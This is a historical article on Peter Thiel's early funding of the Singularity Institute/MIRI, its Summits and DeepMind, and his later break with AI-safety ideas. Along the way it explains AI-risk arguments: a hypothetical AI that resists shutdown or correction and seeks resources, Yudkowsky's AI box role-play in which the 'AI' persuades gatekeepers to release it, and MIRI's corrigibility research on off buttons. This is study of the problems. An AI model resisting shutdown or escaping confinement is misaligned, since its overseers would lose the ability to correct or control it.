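# Early technology-billionaire funders of AI risk research who became its critics

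## Yudkowsky's institute and the idea of AI risk before 2005

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and AI safety is research and policy meant to reduce that risk. In the early 2000s few scientists in the field gave the subject any attention, and the first organizations to study it depended on private donations, some from people who had made fortunes in technology. One of these donors, the investor Peter Thiel, later became a fierce opponent of the ideas he had helped fund, and he now describes campaigns to slow AI as the work of the Antichrist. Elon Musk was also an early donor, but it is less clear whether he turned against those ideas.

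Thiel's money went to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In the years before he founded it, Yudkowsky was trying to bring about superhuman AI as fast as he could, and he only gradually came to fear it. The timing of that change is relevant to what Thiel could have thought he was funding.

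Thiel co-founded the online payment company PayPal in 1998 and became rich when eBay bought it in 2002. He later co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies, armies and companies, and the venture capital firm Founders Fund. After meeting Yudkowsky, he became a key donor to the institute and spoke for it in public.

### Full speed toward the singularity

The singularity is a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people cause runaway technical progress. The argument is that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can build an even better one, and so on, at a pace that no longer depends on human thought. The mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" for it in the 1990s. The process would eventually produce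 a superintelligence, which the *Superintelligence FAQ* defines as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

As a teenager in the 1990s, Yudkowsky argued for reaching superintelligence quickly on the mailing list of the Extropians, a loose and mostly libertarian group who hoped that technology would lift the limits on human life, including aging. The list was one of the main places to debate such ideas at the time. He wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, when he was 17, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology that supplies most of the exact dates for this period. On January 1, 2000, he sent "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and two other lists.

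Why the hurry? Partly he feared that people would invent weapons built from molecule-sized machines before anyone had a superintelligence to deal with them. But he also had what he took for a proof. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays about his younger self that he published in September 2008, reconstructs it. Either life has a meaning or it does not. Call the probability that it does *p*, and suppose that if life has no meaning every outcome is worth zero. Then

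expected value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero whatever you do, so it doesn't affect any comparison between actions, and you can reason as though life certainly had meaning. People have failed for thousands of years to agree on what that meaning is. A superintelligence could find out and, he assumed, would then act on it. Anyone who objected that it would wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that doing so was right, or that nothing was right or wrong, in which case building the machine was not wrong either.

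The older Yudkowsky sees many flaws in this argument. One is that zero isn't special, since the term would cancel just as well if every outcome were worth 100. A worse flaw is an assumption he didn't write down at the time, that logic able to compel any mind must be the same thing people mean by "right." Without that assumption, nothing connects the machine's intelligence to its good behavior.

### The Atkinses' gift and the change of mind

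Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute on July 27, 2000, with start-up money from Brian Atkins. On its tax return, the institute described its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence," wording that it used from 2000 to 2006, according to Timelines Wiki. Charities file these returns after their financial year ends, so the word "Friendly" is weak evidence of the founders' intentions in July.

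Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when it struck him that some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life had no meaning. (If he remembers correctly, this was probably in the second half of the year.) He could have dismissed this under his own theory, since in a meaningless world nobody's preferences count. He didn't, and one reason was Atkins: "He would probably prefer not to die, even if life were meaningless." Atkins was already funding the institute, and Yudkowsky thought that a person who gives out of altruism should never have cause to regret it. So he began to ask how to specify a fallback morality and write it into a machine, and for the first time he had to work out details that his old proof had let him skip.

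The institute released version 0.9 of "Creating Friendly AI" on April 18, 2001, less than nine months after its founding, and version 1.0 on June 15. From then on, it publicly held that the goals of an advanced AI need deliberate design.

In 2001, Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI would cause a catastrophe. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he writes that he saw friendly AI at the time as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that his proof was wrong. He gave up an earlier scheme for an open-source crash program, but he still wanted to move at once, and the institute planned to start writing code as soon as it had enough money. In July 2001 it launched a programming language, Flare, for this purpose.

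Yudkowsky's full break came later, when he was comparing human intelligence with natural selection. While writing a science fiction story, he invented a third case, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thinking. From the three cases he drew the general idea of an optimization process, which is anything that narrows the future to a small range of possibilities. He says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he could then see that his 1997 design, if anyone had managed to build it, would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use, killing everyone in the process.

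Yudkowsky says he does not trust his memory for the order of these events or even the year. His essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* puts the realization in "late 2002," while Yudkowsky and Ruby's later index to the same essays, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the last stage in 2003. The realization led him to stop wanting to write code and start saying that he did not know how to do it safely. The institute canceled Flare in 2003, which is consistent with this change, though it may have had other reasons.

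By mid-2001 the institute was publishing on how to make AI friendly. By late 2002 or 2003 its leading thinker had concluded that an AI built without that work would probably kill everyone. The second date rests on one man's recollection, but it would have to be wrong by two years or more to fall after Thiel's support began, which Timelines Wiki puts in December 2005.

### The basic argument for AI risk

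Yudkowsky eventually reduced the argument to numbered premises and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of them he denied. Caplan (2016) published the list with his answers. Some of its terms ("orthogonality thesis," "instrumental convergence") are newer than the institute's early papers, but the reasoning is close to what Yudkowsky says he had worked out by 2003.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that a system's capability does not determine its goals. He describes a capable system as having a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes, and a separate utility function that scores those outcomes. Changing the utility function while keeping the model produces an equally capable system that pursues different outcomes. Greater intelligence improves the model but does not change the utility function. Caplan complained about the jargon but agreed that AIs are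 not "automatically nice."

The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. More energy, material and computing power help with nearly everything, and a system that is switched off achieves nothing. A system could therefore harm people without hating them. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Human bodies contain atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving people alive would mean making fewer.

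Finally, a mistake may be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from accidents and fix the next version, but a system that is more capable than its makers and has a reason to resist correction may prevent them from doing so. Yudkowsky came to think that being the most careful team in the field was therefore not enough, because even the best project could fall short of what the problem required, and then everyone would die.

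People who reject the conclusion can dispute several steps in the argument. A capable machine *could* have terrible goals, but that does not show which goals a real method of building one would produce. The claim that it would seek resources and survival assumes a system that plans far ahead and pursues its goal without limit, which many useful programs do not do. The claim about irreversibility depends heavily on speed, because if many systems of similar strength improve gradually, people get repeated chances to notice trouble and correct it. In 2003 nobody could settle any of this by experiment, since no machine came near the abilities in question, so the institute was asking donors to act on an argument.

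### Friendly AI as the answer

Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligent AI designed so that its goals are good for people. The design has to give the machine good goals and preserve them while the machine rewrites itself. Listing moral rules seemed hopeless to him because people disagree about the rules and a superintelligence could find any gap in the list. His paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition," from about May 2004, proposed a less direct approach, in which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where those wishes agreed.

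An obvious alternative is to keep the machine locked up and only talk to it. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 with the AI box experiment, a role-playing game in which he played the AI and another person played a gatekeeper meant to keep it confined. The gatekeeper let him out in both rounds, in March and July. The game shows that he already thought an advanced AI might need confining some months before the break he dates to the end of that year, though two rounds prove little about real machines.

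The standard objection to putting friendliness first is that someone else will build powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do) sooner. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* argued that solving friendliness will take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so whoever waits for the solution will probably not be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both points seem right but incomplete, and the problem is hard because a careful group that holds back protects nobody if a careless one goes ahead.

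Yudkowsky did not at this point call on governments to stop careless AI developers. In 2001 he was still repeating the usual arguments that governments cannot sensibly ban or control new technologies, and in 2008 he thought those arguments "more or less correct." He had only lost faith that science or private industry would do better. A libertarian investor looking at the institute in 2005 would have found an organization that feared AI but still planned to build it. The institute's call for an international halt, and the deep pessimism that went with it, came much later.

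### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two communities that later took up AI risk did not yet exist under their present names. One was the rationalists, who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings and the website LessWrong. The community began partly as a recruitment effort. In an April 2003 update, Yudkowsky said that the institute needed bright programmers and mentioned plans for a book on rationality to attract talent. He wrote blog posts instead. According to the EA Forum, the group blog Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors, and Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in March 2009 with his own posts as its first material. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* traces the rationalist style to the comments section of Overcoming Bias. Rationalists share an interest in forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on them. Yudkowsky hoped that people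 who learned to do this would be persuaded by his case about AI, and many were.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. It took its name in 2011 and grew largely out of efforts to find the charities that help the world's poor most per dollar. Part of the movement treats AI risk as a priority, reasoning that preventing extinction would protect everyone alive and everyone who might live afterward. Other effective altruists give to malaria prevention or work on farm animal welfare, and some of them regard spending on AI as a diversion.

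Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily in people and money. According to Timelines Wiki, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, strengthened its ties to effective altruism. In 2020 the institute received what was then its largest grant, $7.7 million over two years, from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to that movement. Still, a person can be a rationalist without wanting to give money away, or an effective altruist without having read Yudkowsky. The difference matters in Thiel's case because the people he funded in the 2000s were the core of what became the rationalists, whereas many years later he reportedly warned OpenAI's chief executive about effective altruists.

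The institute was very small around the time Thiel arrived. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004, and on February 2, 2005, it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where the technology investors were. That year its people gave talks on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something as final) at Stanford University and two futurist gatherings. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic volume published in 2008. On December 20, 2005, the institute opened a fund drive in which Thiel matched other people's donations.

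## Thiel's gifts, the Singularity Summits and DeepMind, 2005–2015

Yudkowsky met Thiel in 2005 at a dinner of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, according to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had moved to the Bay Area that February, which probably helped bring about the meeting.

Much of what follows about the institute's early money comes from a LessWrong reader with no ties to it, who examined its tax returns for 2002 to 2009. The reader posted a draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), and then a fuller version, *SIAI* (2011), using the institute's initials at the time. Another reader, commenting on the draft, argued that the institute would never have won Thiel's support while based in Atlanta, because donors like to meet the people they fund. This is a guess, though the dates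 are consistent with it.

### The first gifts

Thiel agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations during a drive that ran until February 19, 2006. According to Timelines Wiki, the drive reached that limit, so it raised about $200,000, half of it from Thiel.

The drive raised more than the institute had at the start of 2006, by either of two figures for its balance. The institute's 2006 tax return gave $95,105. The reader who checked the returns expected $165,284 from the previous year's figures and traced most of the gap to 2005 expenses that the institute had left out of its balance.

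Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors on February 13, 2006, six days before the drive closed. Donations rose markedly that year and stayed higher, which *SIAI* attributes to new large donors. Pay for the institute's officers also jumped in 2006.

Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a short profile on a longevity website, credits Thiel with half of a $400,000 matching fund announced in May 2007, or $200,000. The tax filings show only $125,000 from him for that year. The two figures may not conflict, since a matching donor pays only as much as other people give, and some of the money may have arrived in a different year. The filings are the better evidence of what the institute received in 2007.

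The institute had other large donors besides Thiel in 2007. Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Total donations were therefore at least $323,000, and Thiel's share was at most 39 percent.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute started the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had become the best-known popular writer on the singularity. Thiel took part in the first Summit, a one-day event at Stanford University on May 13. The institute then held one every year until 2012, moving between the Bay Area and New York. Thiel took part again in New York in 2011.

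The first two Summits were free to attend, so donors and the institute's general funds covered most of the cost. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about four-fifths of what Thiel gave that year. In 2008 the institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsorship, and by 2010 the event made a surplus.

The institute's revenue from programs rose from $158,891 in 2010 to $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012, according to tax data in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, published by the news organization ProPublica. In the earlier filings, this revenue came entirely from the Summit. It fell to $1,203 in 2013, after the institute sold the Summit. Most of the earlier money went on running the Summit, but Thiel no longer had to pay for it.

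The speakers held different views of AI. In New York in 2009, Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks," and his colleague Anna Salamon gave two, one of them on how to shape an intelligence explosion, the runaway process that Good had described. Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, talked about reaching beneficial AGI through virtual pets and robot children. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke in 2012, when the program also covered neuroscience and human enhancement.

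People could therefore fund the Summits or appear at them because they were enthusiastic about the singularity, without accepting Yudkowsky's argument that it would probably kill everyone. Thiel's involvement is good evidence that he wanted people to take the subject seriously, but much weaker evidence that he was afraid of AI.

On December 6, 2012, Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had helped found, announced that it was buying the Summit. The institute changed its name the following month and turned to mathematical research on friendly AI. Some supporters welcomed the narrower focus, while others worried that the Summit would lose its emphasis on the long term under its new owner. In selling the Summit, the institute gave up the part of its work that most celebrated technology and in which Thiel had been most visible.

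### How much Thiel gave

Secondary accounts often put Thiel's gifts to the institute at about $1.6 million. MIRI's own donor list, *Top Contributors* (last updated on April 30, 2026), confirms this, crediting the Thiel Foundation, his private charity, with $1,627,000.

The list has no separate entry for Thiel himself, although the institute elsewhere reports a gift from "Peter Thiel," so it probably combines his personal gifts with the foundation's. Its totals for recent donors also include matching funds that their gifts attracted. If the institute counted past donors the same way, Thiel's own money could come to somewhat less than the list shows.

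The table lists the four Thiel gifts with known dates and amounts alongside the institute's revenue, which ProPublica reports from 2010 onward. Any other gifts from him are part of the remainder.

| Period | Thiel's gift | Source for the gift | Institute's revenue | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005–February 2006 | $100,000 | Timelines Wiki | | |
| 2007 | $125,000 | *SIAI* | | at most 39% of donations |
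| 2008–2009 | in the remainder | | | |
| About 2010 | $250,000 | GiveWell (2011) | $914,898 | 27.3% |
| 2011 | in the remainder | | $946,356 | |
| 2012 | in the remainder | | $1,633,946 | |
| March 2013–February 2014 | $250,000 | MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) | $1,722,383 (2013) | 14.5% |
| Remainder | $902,000 | total minus the dated gifts | | |
| All years | $1,627,000 | MIRI | | |

The figure for about 2010 comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky talked to the institute's staff in February 2011. They told him they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, and spent about $500,000 a year. On those numbers, Thiel's share was between 36 and 50 percent. But the tax return shows $756,002 in donations alone for 2010, which would make his share 33 percent. The two periods don't match exactly, and the staff were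 giving round numbers in conversation, so a third of donations is the better estimate.

A third is still a large share for one donor. In April 2011, the reader who checked the tax returns described the institute as "heavily dependent on donations from Peter Thiel" and thought that losing any major donor would force it to cut its work. The fuller version of the review refers more generally to a heavy reliance on large donors. A commenter under the draft wondered whether Thiel gave more than everyone else combined, but the tax return shows that he did not in 2010.

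In November 2009 an intern at the institute discovered that a former contractor had embezzled from it. The institute reported a loss of $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. The theft could have given him a reason to stop donating, but he made his 2010 gift of $250,000 within about 15 months of the discovery.

The undated remainder is more than half of the total, so it isn't possible to give an exact share for every year. But the total sets limits. The institute's revenue from 2010 through 2013 was $5,217,583. If the two dated gifts of $250,000 were all that Thiel gave in those four years, then

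smallest share = 500,000 ÷ 5,217,583 = 9.6%

If instead the whole remainder also arrived in those years, he gave $1,402,000, and

largest share = 1,402,000 ÷ 5,217,583 = 26.9%

The true figure is probably well within these limits, because some of the remainder must belong to earlier years. Both sums assume that the second $250,000 arrived before the end of 2013, though it may have come in the following two months. Thiel was a leading donor to the institute from the end of 2005 until at least 2013, but he was never its only important donor in the years with good records.

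### DeepMind

In 2010 Yudkowsky, whose work on AI risk Thiel funded, introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who wanted to start an AI company in London. Thiel invested $2.25 million in what became DeepMind. Elon Musk later invested, and Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind aimed to build AGI, which Yudkowsky expected to end in disaster unless someone first worked out how to make it friendly.

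The investment was 38 percent larger than all of his recorded gifts to the institute combined. This doesn't show that he cared more about building AI than about making it safe, since he could hope to recover an investment but not a gift. But a person convinced that a successful AGI company would probably kill everyone would have little use for a share of its profits. In 2010 Thiel must have thought that DeepMind was a long way from succeeding, that it could succeed safely, or that the danger was much smaller than Yudkowsky said.

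Yudkowsky's part in it is harder to judge. If somebody was going to build AGI anyway, it was better for the builders to be people who knew the argument for AI risk, and an introduction to a sympathetic investor might keep them in touch with the people making that argument. But a new laboratory needs money more than almost anything else, and each well-funded laboratory gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which leaves less time for the work Yudkowsky thought had to come first. Which effect is larger depends on whether the company would have found the money elsewhere, and nobody can know that now.

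The institute had not given up on building AI. In May 2007 it changed its stated mission to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI. The next year it helped start OpenCog, an open-source project meant to lead to AGI. Goertzel led the project and worked on it as the institute's director of research until 2010. Even the institute's 2013 mission statement, which put research first, kept the option of building a smarter-than-human machine "as necessary." Thiel could have seen the institute and DeepMind as two bets on the same future, which bears on his later account of what he had been paying for.

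### MetaMed, Leverage Research and the 2013 summit

Thiel also funded other projects by people around the institute. Michael Vassar, its president from 2009, left in 2012 to co-found MetaMed, a company that sold personalized reviews of the medical literature to wealthy clients. Thiel put in $500,000, twice his largest dated gift to the institute, and the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn was also involved. MetaMed was a test of the rationalist claim that careful reasoning would beat ordinary experts in their own fields, and was unrelated to AI.

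Thiel also donated to Leverage Research, a nonprofit that studied psychology and looked for ways to improve the world. In 2013, ten years before he reportedly warned Altman about effective altruists, Thiel spoke at the Effective Altruism Summit, which Leverage organized and which was one of the young movement's first large gatherings. Speaking there did not mean he shared all of the audience's beliefs, and effective altruism was then at least as much about global poverty as about AI.

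### The last gift and the donors who followed

Thiel's last dated gift is the $250,000 that the institute received between March 2013 and February 2014. He may have given again after that, but apparently not after August 2019. The Live Forever Club profile, last updated that month, already listed the total of $1,627,000, and the institute's list still showed the same figure in April 2026. The list also places the Thiel Foundation among past contributors, which means it gave less than $500 in the previous five years.

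The size of the remaining $902,000 suggests that Thiel stopped giving earlier. If he gave nothing after February 2014 and the $902,000 was spread over 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012, he gave an average of $225,500 in each of those years, close to the $250,000 he gave in the two later years with records. A later gift would also fit the total but isn't needed to explain it.

Thiel still had money for charity. According to ProPublica's *The Thiel Foundation*, the foundation's charitable spending was $7.9 million in 2013, $11.2 million in 2014 and $9.4 million in 2015. Even at their height, his gifts to the institute were a minor part of this. A gift of $250,000 is about 3 percent of the foundation's 2013 spending, so ending it would have been a small decision for Thiel and need not have involved a quarrel.

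The institute's revenue fell 35 percent, from $1,722,383 in 2013 to $1,127,845 in 2014. Asset sales accounted for 83 percent of the drop, because they brought a gain of $365,806 in 2013 and a loss of $129,329 in 2014. Donations fell by $91,863, or 7 percent, which is much less than the $250,000 that Thiel had been giving.

The institute's spending rose from $702,093 in 2013 to $947,787 in 2014 and $1,652,563 in 2015. It had dropped sharply the year before, when the institute sold the Summit and its program for teaching rationality became a separate organization. The 2011 reviewer had feared that losing a large donor would force the institute to cut spending, but this did not happen because it had other large donors by then.

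Other donors began to replace Thiel while he was still giving. In the winter of 2010–2011, Tallinn and Edwin Evans took on the role Thiel had played five years earlier by offering to match donations up to $125,000. Evans was chairman of the institute's board by 2014. In the year of Thiel's last dated gift, the largest donation came from Jed McCaleb, a developer of the Ripple payment network, who gave XRP, the network's currency, officially valued at $525,000. The institute soon sold about a quarter of it for about $227,000, so the whole gift was probably worth more than the official value. Tallinn gave $100,000 that year, and other individuals gave a total of $690,000, including money their employers added.

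Many of these people had come to the institute through Yudkowsky's writing, and his readers had become a source of money that did not depend on any one investor. The institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it, and about 35 replied. Twenty-one named his posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named the Harry Potter fan fiction he had started in 2010 to teach rationality. The institute also found it very hard to win donors who didn't already know its ideas.

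Soares (2015), who had become the institute's executive director that year, announced that its summer drive had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, its largest total up to then. That was two and a half times Thiel's last dated gift.

Larger funders followed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000, despite strong reservations, and thought it would probably renew the grant. Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of the institute in 2012, was one of the three people behind that judgment. Open Philanthropy has now given $15.9 million in all, almost ten times as much as Thiel. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000, who now also include Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and three anonymous Ethereum investors.

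## How Thiel and the institute moved apart, 2013–2023

Thiel has explained the break in two talks, both given years after his last known gift. He gave the first, "The End of the Future," at an academic freedom conference on November 4, 2022, according to the program (Stanford, 2022). He told nearly the same story in January 2023 at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Recordings of both are public. Marginal Revolution's *Videos from the Stanford academic freedom conference* (2022) linked to the first, and New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) transcribes the relevant part of the second, beginning about 20 minutes into the talk.

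### Thiel's account

At Stanford, Thiel said he had been "peripherally" involved with some futurist groups in the East Bay, including the Singularity Institute. As he remembered it, the people there thought AGI would be the most important technology in history and wanted to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015 he realized that they no longer seemed to be working hard on it and had become more pessimistic about where it would lead. He compared what was left to a camp at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, and said the group had gone "from transhumanist to Luddite" in 15 years. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Thiel uses "Luddite" to mean anyone who wants to stop or slow science and technology.

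At Oxford, Thiel described the early optimism in stronger terms. He said the institute had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology" while accepting that people had to be a little careful. By 2015 he had "reconnected" with many of the people involved and found they were not pushing AI as they had before. In both talks, he said an April 2022 post by Yudkowsky had finally confirmed his suspicion.

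The two versions differ on when the fear of AI began. At Oxford, Thiel said that around 2003 people had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power but not yet about AI. At Stanford, he conceded that the danger had been "deeply in the logic of the whole AI program" for decades, because nobody could ever know that a superhuman AGI was aligned with human goals. He said people had avoided this problem for 20 years and then one day woke up in despair. If so, the institute had faced up to an old problem, which makes it harder to accuse its members of changing sides.

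Thiel also left unclear whether he thought the problem was real. A commenter on *Peter Thiel's speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation*, a LessWrong post about the 27-minute speech, complained that he offered no argument against AI risk itself. Thiel's account describes how a group's mood changed, and much of it can be checked against what the group published.

### What the institute published while he was giving

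Thiel is right that the institute set out to build AGI. Timelines Wiki describes Yudkowsky's main writings from 1998 to 2002 as foundational documents about designing superhuman AI, and the institute's 2007 mission statement still listed developing AGI as its purpose. A donor who arrived in 2005 had good reason to think he was funding an attempt to build AGI.

But caution was a much larger part of the project than Thiel remembers. "Creating Friendly AI," which the institute released in 2001, is a book-length treatment of how to design an AI's goals. Yudkowsky argued there that people wrongly picture an AI as a human in disguise, who will resent its makers and rebel. An AI would have neither resentment nor kindness unless somebody built it in. He proposed that an AI treat its stated goals as an imperfect guess at what its programmers meant, and their corrections as evidence about the right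 answer, so that it would have a reason to accept correction. He also opposed regulating AI or giving it up, and favored supporting projects that took friendliness seriously. Nothing else the institute published comes as close to the attitude Thiel describes.

Thiel had been a leading donor for more than two years when Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" appeared in 2008. It contains the best-known wording of Yudkowsky's basic argument: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." Anyone who read the chapter could see that the institute expected a badly designed superintelligence to cause human extinction.

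The chapter also sorts ways of reducing the danger by whether they need cooperation from everyone, from a majority, or from only one group with enough talent and money. Yudkowsky thought that plans needing everyone were unworkable, because a single developer who refused could ruin them, and that plans needing a majority might work if there were decades to carry them out. The institute was a bet on one group solving the problem. In 2023 he demanded a worldwide halt to AI development, which needs nearly everyone's cooperation and is therefore the kind of plan he had considered hopeless in 2008.

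Throughout the years of Thiel's support, the institute therefore believed that AI could kill everyone. Its view of how likely it was to solve the problem changed, and so did what it wanted the rest of the world to do. Thiel's complaint has some merit if it is about those changes, but it is wrong if he means that he funded optimists who later discovered a danger.

Thiel may have known the institute mainly through its Summits and conversations with its staff rather than its papers. That would explain his memory of the mood. But he knew its main argument, since he repeated part of it in 2014.

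### Thiel on AI in 2014 and 2015

Thiel's book *Zero to One*, written with Blake Masters, came out in September 2014, a few months after the latest possible date of his last known gift. In a chapter on people and machines, he argued that computers and people are good at different things and will mostly work together. He considered the replacement of people by computers a matter for the 22nd century. He rejected as foolish both the Luddites, who would not build machines that might someday replace people, and the "crazed futurists," who thought we should build them.

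After a lecture on the book, someone asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Elon Musk. *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* transcribes his answer, in which he sounds more worried than he does in the book. He compared the arrival of AGI to aliens landing on Earth, and said people would first ask whether the aliens were friendly, not what they meant for the economy. He worried less than Musk because he thought AGI was unlikely to happen soon. Still, he called it a tail risk (an unlikely event with very large consequences) and probably the one worrisome area of technology. He gave the same reason as the institute: "I don't think we have a clue as to how to make it friendly."

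A reader commenting on the transcript objected that Thiel was mixing up how dangerous AGI would be with how soon it would come. The objection is fair, but the timing also affects what one should do. If nobody knows how to make AGI friendly, the problem is an emergency if AGI is 20 years away, but if it is a century away, there is plenty of time for research and an investor can reasonably put his money elsewhere. Thiel and the institute could therefore agree about the nature of the danger in 2014 and still react to it very differently.

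His views on progress help explain why a loss of enthusiasm would bother him. In a 2015 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company* (Conversations with Tyler), he rejected Kurzweil's picture of technology accelerating on its own while people watch. He was more pessimistic than Kurzweil and thought the future depended on what people chose to do. On this view, progress stops when the people working on it lose interest. He already believed this had happened in most fields outside computing.

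When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, it named Thiel among its backers. That was the year he says he became disappointed with the institute. OpenAI used much of the same language as the institute about benefiting humanity, but it intended to start building advanced AI at once. Backing it was consistent with what Thiel later said he had wanted from the institute.

### The institute's turn to mathematics

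After selling the Summit and changing its name, the institute was a small research group that ran workshops in mathematical logic. It received Thiel's last known gift in the first year after these changes.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained the new strategy to Karnofsky in October 2013, in a conversation Open Philanthropy published as *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Karnofsky asked whether the research was likely to directly affect how AI turned out, and whether it was reaching the right people. He suggested that the institute had two goals, to do useful work and to attract a community able to continue it. Yudkowsky replied, "I guess so," and added that he had never had much hope for approaching some unrelated AGI project.

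One example they discussed was the work of Paul Christiano, a young researcher who had helped produce a result on probability and logic at a workshop in November 2012. The problem it addressed comes from machines that rewrite themselves. Before an AI replaces itself with an improved version, it should check that the new version's reasoning can be trusted. But logicians proved in the twentieth century that a consistent system of ordinary logic, if it is rich enough to do arithmetic, cannot define truth for its own statements or prove itself consistent. Christiano and his colleagues replaced true and false with probabilities. They showed that a system could assign a probability *P* to every statement *φ* in such a way that

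if *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*") = 1

If the system gives a statement a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that the probability it gives is in that range. It can describe its own beliefs to any precision short of exactness, and this slight inexactness prevents the paradoxes that defeat ordinary logic. The result is about how a future AI might reason about itself, but it didn't help anyone build one in 2013.

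Another project asked how to make an AI that lets people switch it off. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published the paper, "Corrigibility," in January 2015. Suppose an AI scores outcomes in one way, *N*, during normal operation and in another way, *S*, once someone presses its off button. If it expects a higher score with the button unpressed, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects a higher score with the button pressed, it has a reason to press the button itself. The obvious repair is to add a correction to the second score:

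score after pressing = *S* + (expected *N* if unpressed − expected *S* if pressed)

The two expectations are now equal, so the AI has no reason to cause or prevent a press of the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to put one in the next machine it builds. The researchers examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements. An off button sounds like an easy part of the problem, so results like this would discourage people who had hoped to solve the rest.

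Thiel says he was disappointed when he came back to the institute in 2015, as anyone expecting to find people writing code for an AGI would have been. His word "Luddite" fits less well. At that point the institute was trying to work out how to build a safe AI, not campaigning to slow AI down, and its 2013 mission statement had left open the possibility of building one itself.

The institute's caution about progress became more explicit in 2018, when it began keeping new research private by default. An employee, commenting under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), confirms that the institute did this for fear of speeding up progress toward superintelligence. A group that withholds its findings for that reason has plainly stopped pushing for AI to arrive faster. This supports Thiel's description of how the institute was changing, but the policy came three years after the date he gives.

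### Communist AI and Google's laboratory in Beijing

By January 2018, Thiel was talking about AI differently. In a debate at Stanford with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, he said that "crypto is libertarian, AI is communist." He argued that cryptocurrencies spread power among many people, while AI concentrates it. Central planning had failed in the Soviet Union partly because officials could not gather and process enough information to run an economy. A government with large amounts of data and machines to analyze it might succeed, or at least watch its citizens much more closely. He pointed to the Chinese Communist Party, which liked AI and disliked cryptocurrency.

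In 2014 Thiel had called AI a political question because an AGI might be unfriendly, as aliens might be. In 2018 his political concern was which people would control AI. He may still have had the earlier worry, since he was now talking about existing systems that could recognize faces and sort records, and he thought AGI was far off. But the danger he described in 2018 came from governments using AI, and his later objections to AI safety start from that concern.

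His attack on Google the following year was also about governments. In July 2019 he told a conference of nationalist conservatives in Washington that the FBI and CIA should investigate the company, and on August 1 he made the case in a *New York Times* op-ed, "Good for Google, Bad for America." Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing while declining to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. Thiel told readers to forget science fiction, because ordinary tools such as computer vision were already valuable to any army. He argued that because the Chinese government expects civilian research to serve its military, work done in Beijing would help a rival of the United States. Google denied that it worked with the Chinese military. Thiel had a commercial interest in the argument, because Palantir sells software to the Pentagon.

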